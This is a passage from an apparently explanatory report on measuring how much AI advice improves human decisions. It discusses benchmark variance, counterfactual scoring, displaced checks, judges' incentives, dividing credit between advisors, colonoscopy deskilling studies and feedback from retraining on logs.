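The difference between ARIA and the fixed rule would have a standard error of 5.7 points if all 150 runs were independent, and 9.9 points if the three runs of each task always gave the same result. The actual standard error is between these values, and comparing the methods task by task could reduce it. Either way, ARIA's 6.7-point lead over the fixed rule could easily be due to chance, while its 20-point lead over random timing probably isn't.

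On Terminal-Bench, ARIA and the fixed rule both solved 34.7%, though each succeeded in 12 runs where the other failed. Separately trained versions of ARIA often disagreed about when to call the advisor. The results come from only one pair of models. OpenAI had also already found signs that models memorized some SWE-bench Verified problems during training, so some of the advice that looks good on that benchmark may come from answers the advisor memorized.

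### Chess moves and stock prices

In some fields, an evaluator can calculate how a rejected option would have turned out without rerunning anything. A chess engine, for example, can search ahead from any position and score it in units worth about one pawn each. Suppose a coach suggests moving a knight, and the player moves a bishop instead. If the engine scores her position at +0.8 after the knight move and +0.2 after the bishop move, rejecting the advice lowered her score by 0.6 pawns.

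Using the engine to compare the two moves assumes that both players would go on to play about as well as the engine. The knight move may be better only if she finds a difficult sacrifice four moves later. If she would have missed it, the bishop move may have been the better choice for her. The evaluator could test this by having programs that imitate players of her level finish the game many times from both positions. The engine must also be much stronger than the advisor. If the coach is the same engine, its advice will tend to look good because the same engine is used to give the advice and to evaluate it.

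Market prices make the calculation simpler. Suppose an advisor recommends a share at $50, and an investor leaves her money in a savings account that pays 4% instead. A year later the share is worth $55 and has paid a dividend of $1, for a return of 12%. The forgone value of the advice is 8 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that her purchase wouldn't have changed the price, which is reasonable for someone who buys 20 shares. But a fund that bought a twentieth of the company would have pushed up the price as it bought, and so earned less than 12%. The calculation also assumes that she would have held the shares for the full year, although many investors sell after a sharp fall.

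Knowing the return on a rejected share doesn't remove luck either. If the returns on single shares differ from the market's by about 30 percentage points in a typical year, an evaluator needs roughly 1,800 independent recommendations to detect an average advantage of 2 points. Shares in the same industry rise and fall together, so the evaluator would actually need more.

### No second first attempt

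An evaluator can't erase a clinician's memory of a case before asking her to decide it again. If she decides without advice first, any improvement after she sees the advice may come from considering the case a second time, as with the revised care plans in Kano. If she sees the advice first, she can't forget it when asked to decide alone.

Waiting between decisions can help when the case stays the same. In some radiology studies, doctors read the same scans twice, several weeks apart, once with AI and once without, in random order. By the second reading they have probably forgotten most of the scans. But this gives two judgments about each scan and only one outcome for the patient, because the patient received only one course of treatment.

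People also change as they receive advice. After a year of it, a clinician may make better decisions alone or may have lost the habit of checking for herself, and waiting a few weeks will not undo either change. An AI agent avoids this problem only if the evaluator also erases whatever it has stored from earlier runs, because notes kept between tasks could carry advice into the run that is meant to have none.

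The other people in a case can't start again either. A real customer would remember the first conversation with the agent and might be angrier the second time. In τ²-bench, the customer is a program, so each run can begin with a fresh one. But simulating people introduces other errors. In the British chatbot study, simulated patients did much better than real ones.

A clinic can still replay its advisor because the log holds a copy of the notes from each visit. The evaluator can run a new version of the model on last year's notes and count how often its proposals differ from the old ones. If they differ at only 1% of visits, the new version can't do much more good or harm than the old one through its proposals alone. At 30%, the old trial results may no longer apply, and the evaluator would need new visits to learn how clinicians respond to the new version.

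## Attributing outcomes when advice acts beyond the single decision

Most of the methods so far treat each case separately, with one proposal, one choice and one outcome. But advice can also change which tests a clinician orders, whether she feels free to disagree, and how well she works on days when the advisor is turned off. A log entry for a single visit can miss all these effects.

### The check nobody made

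After receiving advice, a clinician can often still gather more information by ordering a test or reading old records. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a decision-maker who sees advice, chooses how much more information to gather, and then acts. They show that true and informative advice can make final decisions worse, because the decision-maker may conclude that another check is no longer worthwhile.

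In their example, of every 100 patients, 30 have a mild illness and gain 1 point from treatment, 10 have a severe illness and gain 3 points, and 60 lose 3 points because they have a condition that makes the treatment harmful. The AI identifies every severely ill patient but can't tell the other two groups apart. Suppose it recommends treating only the severely ill patients.

In the paper, the clinician can gather any amount of further information. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose instead that she can only order a perfect test, which takes 0.5 points of effort per patient. Without advice, testing all 100 patients lets her treat the 40 who benefit. They gain 60 points and the tests require 50 points of effort, so testing is worthwhile. With advice, she treats the 10 severe patients without a test. Testing the other 90 would find the 30 mild patients and gain 30 points, but it would require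 45 points of effort, so she doesn't test them.

| | Patients tested | Patients treated | Benefit to patients | Cost of tests | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 100 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| With advice | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The clinician is acting sensibly, since the net result improves from 10 to 30, but the benefit to patients halves. In the paper's version, with flexible information, this benefit falls by about 18%, from 0.364 to 0.300 points per patient.

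A decision log could show the opposite. Before any test, the clinician's best provisional decision is to treat nobody, because treating all 100 patients would do more harm than good. The log would show that the advice changed 10 decisions and gained 30 points. It would show no effect in the other 90 cases, because the proposal matches both the provisional and the final decision. These cases include the 30 mild patients whom she would have tested and treated without the advice. An evaluator who examined only disagreements would miss all of the harm, but a randomised comparison of all visits would detect it.

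Chen and colleagues recommend recording follow-up tests, record reviews and searches as well as final decisions. To find out which checks the advice displaced, the clinic would also need these records from visits without advice.

As the advice becomes more informative, decision quality can fall at first and recover only when the advice is good enough to replace the missing check. Advice can also divert attention. In another of the paper's examples, advice that makes a routine condition seem more likely leads the decision-maker to spend less effort telling three serious conditions apart, although the loss is under 1%.

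The paper proves that this harm can't occur when there are only two possibilities, such as a clot or no clot, if the cost of information depends on how much uncertainty it removes. This guarantee fails when a test has a fixed price, as many do. Suppose a clot and a strain are equally likely, a correct decision is worth 1 point and a perfect scan costs 0.2. Without advice, the clinician orders the scan and is always right. With advice that is right 90% of the time, the scan would add only 0.1, so she skips it and is wrong 10% of the time.

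The model shows that advice can do this kind of harm, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Advice can also prompt more checks, as it did with anaemia tests in Kano.

### Disagreeing on the record

If a judge releases someone against a recommendation and he commits a crime, she may face criticism that she would have avoided by following the advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this as an extra loss for a decision-maker who rejects the advice and turns out to be wrong.

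Suppose a judge considers a release followed by a crime three times as bad as jailing someone who would have behaved well. She should then release anyone whose risk is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Now suppose that if she rejects a recommendation to jail and the release goes wrong, she also suffers a personal penalty of 2 on the same scale. Her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 2), or about 17%, so she jails people whose risk she puts between 17% and 25%, although she believes releasing them would be better.

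The judge's risk estimates already reflect any information in the recommendation, so the extra downside of going against it changes her decisions even if the advice is worthless. If a program recommended jail at random, she would learn nothing about the defendants from it but would still jail some of them because of it.

A log records a decision as accepted advice whether the judge found the advice convincing or followed it for another reason. Either could explain some of the fall in release rates in the mid-Atlantic city when the recommendation changed to detention. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite a 2023 study by Albright, which found that bail recommendations changed how judges weighed risks.

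To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could ask the judge to estimate each defendant's risk after she has seen the advice. If she releases defendants she rates at 20% risk when there is no recommendation, but jails defendants she rates at 20% when the recommendation is to jail, she is probably avoiding the consequences of disagreeing. The log may even create those consequences if supervisors can see every rejection. A court could test for that by randomly choosing the cases in which supervisors would see a rejection and telling judges before they decide.

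In the model, designers can reduce the problem by making fewer recommendations that the judge has something to lose by rejecting, or by withholding advice when the algorithm is unsure. Withholding advice loses some information, but lets the judge act on what she learned in the courtroom without overruling a recommendation.

### Two advisors, one outcome

An employee may read a recommendation from her company's software and then ask her own chatbot for a second opinion. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studied this with 69 participants who played a city manager as part of a university assignment. In each round, participants made a forecast, such as how many people would apply for a grant, and could revise it after seeing advice. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from a company AI, a personal AI or a human expert.

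When participants saw advice from both AIs, their final forecasts were roughly a weighted average of the company AI's advice (0.37), the personal AI's advice (0.28) and their own first forecast (0.35). When the company AI was the only advisor, its weight was 0.65. Adding the second advisor probably reduced the first one's influence, but the rounds used different forecasting tasks in a fixed order, so the tasks may explain part of the change.

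In other rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds with a four-character code and 24.6% with a ten-character code. Over ten such rounds, 20 participants never saw the advice and three saw it every time. Under the tightest time limit, 31 of 58 attempts to see it failed. A company that logged only its own advice wouldn't know which employees had got a second opinion or looked for one.

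A company that can predict what an employee's personal AI will say might improve the employee's final forecast by giving a wrong answer. If the true figure is 500 and the personal AI will say 560, the company can say 440, so that the two average out to 500. Liu and Sinchaisri tried this and found an average error of 24.9, compared with 30.3 when the company's advice was unadjusted, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants also kept relying on their first forecasts, so the errors didn't cancel out completely. An evaluator who scored the company's advice alone would count an error of 60 against it, even if it had improved the final forecast. But the same advice would be bad for an employee who never consulted the personal AI.

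Even with a complete record, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose clinicians plan to send patients with swollen calves home. The clinic's advisor and the clinicians' own chatbot both suggest testing for a clot, and either suggestion would be enough to change the plan:

| Advice available | Patients who do well, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| Clinic's advisor only | 80 |
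| Chatbot only | 80 |
| Both | 80 |

Together, the two advisors help 10 patients, and either one alone would help 10. If each advisor's credit is the number of patients who would lose out without it, neither gets any, because the other would still help all 10. If credit is instead what each would add to a clinic with no advice, they get 20 between them. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each advisor's contribution over every order in which the clinic could have added them, which gives each credit for 5 patients.

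That division adds up correctly, but it is only a convention. If the clinic's advisor consisted of two programs, either of which would have been enough, the credit would be split among three advisors, at 3.3 patients each. The clinic's share would rise from 5 patients to 6.7, although the patients' outcomes would be the same.

An evaluator can instead ask what would happen if the clinic switched its advisor off. Nothing would change if every clinician uses the chatbot, but 10 fewer patients in every 100 would do well if none does. An evaluator who controls both advisors can randomise each one separately and observe all four combinations.

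### A baseline that moves

The value of advice depends on how well people decide without it, and using an advisor can change how well they decide alone. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, whether the doctor had the AI was randomised by examination date. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

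| Period | AI used | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after AI | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after AI | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

After the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas about 3 percentage points more often with it than without it. But their detection rate with the AI was still about 3 points lower than it had been before the introduction. Chance could explain either difference, but it is a less likely explanation for the 6-point fall in unassisted detection (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). If the AI caused that fall, a trial that began after the AI was introduced would show a benefit but not the earlier loss.

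Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less focused when they work without it. But every centre in the study adopted AI, so something else could have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the patients could have differed in other ways, and a heavier workload could have affected the doctors.

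Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, which may partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, so it is unclear how much the missed growths mattered for patients. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the result as a signal that needs further testing.

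A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
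|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. For the experienced doctors, though, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between.

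Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The studies also used different software and counted different growths.

The baseline can rise too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than doctors who trained without it, although the study covered only six doctors. At Penda, clinicians with AI Consult triggered fewer initial red alerts over time, which suggests they learned from it.

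The right baseline depends on whether a centre already uses AI. If the Polish figures reflect the effect of the AI, a centre that stopped using it could expect detection to fall from 25.3% to 22.4%, at least at first. A centre that has never used AI should compare the 25.3% with the 28.4% that doctors achieved before they had it.

A hospital network could measure both by randomly choosing some sites to go without the advisor for a year or more, and comparing all sites before and after. Randomising cases within each site can't do this, because the same people handle cases with and without advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates a related form of contamination, in which the measured effect of recommendations varies with how often each judge sees them.

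### Retraining on its own log

Developers may retrain an advisor on its recent log, which contains outcomes that its earlier advice changed. In the earlier example of a sepsis alarm, clinicians prevented 30 of the 40 events that 100 patients would otherwise have had. A model retrained on this log would estimate such patients' risk at 10%. If the alarm sounds only when the estimated risk is above 20%, it will not sound for similar patients. Clinicians then give no extra treatment, and 40 of the next 100 patients have the event. Retraining on those outcomes raises the estimate to 40%, so the alarm sounds again.

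An advisor retrained on recorded diagnoses can also learn from its own influence on them. Suppose clinicians working alone would diagnose a muscle strain in 70 of 100 similar patients. The advisor suggests a strain every time, with 70% confidence, and clinicians change their minds in half of the other 30 cases. The log then contains 85 diagnoses of strain. An advisor retrained on that log would suggest a strain with 85% confidence, and its suggestions would match 85% of the recorded diagnoses instead of 70%, although nobody had learned anything new about these patients. If clinicians trust the more confident version more, the next log will contain even fewer diagnoses of anything other than strain.

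A clinic that randomly withholds advice can reduce both problems by retraining the model only on visits where nobody saw the advice. This leaves the developer with less data, and clinicians may still apply habits they learned from earlier advice. The clinic also can't assume that each retrained version's advice is as valuable as the previous version's.

### One merger or one policy

A company may make only one large merger in a decade, and a government may reform its pension system once in a generation. Evaluators then have no similar cases to average over, so they cannot estimate *V* in the usual way, but they can still examine parts of the decision.

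Suppose an AI advisor recommends that a furniture retailer buy a delivery company. The board had been leaning against the purchase but goes ahead. Three years later, the retailer's delivery costs are 15% lower.

Before the board votes, the advisor can forecast intermediate steps, each with a probability and a date. It might give an 80% chance that the regulator approves the deal by March, and an 80% chance that most drivers are still with the company a year later. The evaluator can calculate a Brier score as the dates pass, long before anyone knows whether the merger succeeded.

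A few forecasts are only weak evidence of an advisor's accuracy, however. If an advisor makes ten independent forecasts at 80% and its probabilities are accurate, it will get six or fewer right about 12% of the time. An overconfident advisor whose forecasts come true only 60% of the time will get eight or more right about 17% of the time. Forecasts about one merger also aren't independent, since a single recession could make most of them wrong. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that buying the company was better than not buying it, because nobody can check the forecasts for the option the board rejected.

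Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed for public programmes, asks whether it is reasonable to believe that an action contributed to a result. The evaluator first writes down the steps that should connect the two, then looks for evidence of each step and for other explanations. For the merger, the steps might be:

| Step | Evidence to look for | Another explanation |
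|---|---|---|
| The advice changed the board's decision | A recorded vote before the board saw the advice | A large shareholder was already pressing for the deal |
| The merged company closed duplicate warehouses | Closure dates and leases | The retailer had already planned the closures |
| The closures reduced delivery costs | Costs on affected and unaffected routes | Fuel became cheaper |

If the board had voted against the deal a week before receiving the advice, and costs fell only on routes served by the merged warehouses, the advice probably contributed. If costs fell equally on every route, cheaper fuel is a better explanation. The evaluator should write down the steps before the results arrive, because people can invent a convincing explanation for almost any success afterwards. Contribution analysis can strengthen or weaken the case for the advice, but it can't show how much of the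 15% the advice caused, or whether another use of the money would have earned more.

Pooling similar decisions lets an evaluator estimate an average again, but the cases she compares are less alike. She might collect 40 mergers in which the buyer used the advisor and 40 in which it didn't. If about half of all such mergers succeed, the standard error of the difference in success rates is about 11 percentage points. By the usual rule of thumb, she could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 31 points, far more than most advice is likely to achieve. Companies that use an AI advisor may also be larger or more cautious than others, so even a clear difference might not be due to the advice. The average also wouldn't show whether the advice was good for this retailer.

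A government can sometimes turn one policy into many cases by introducing it in randomly chosen regions first. The evaluator can then estimate the policy's effect, the difference between *Y*(1) and *Y*(0), by comparing those regions with the others. To credit the advisor with that effect, the evaluator also needs evidence of *D*(0), what the government would have done without the advice. Adding more regions doesn't provide that evidence.
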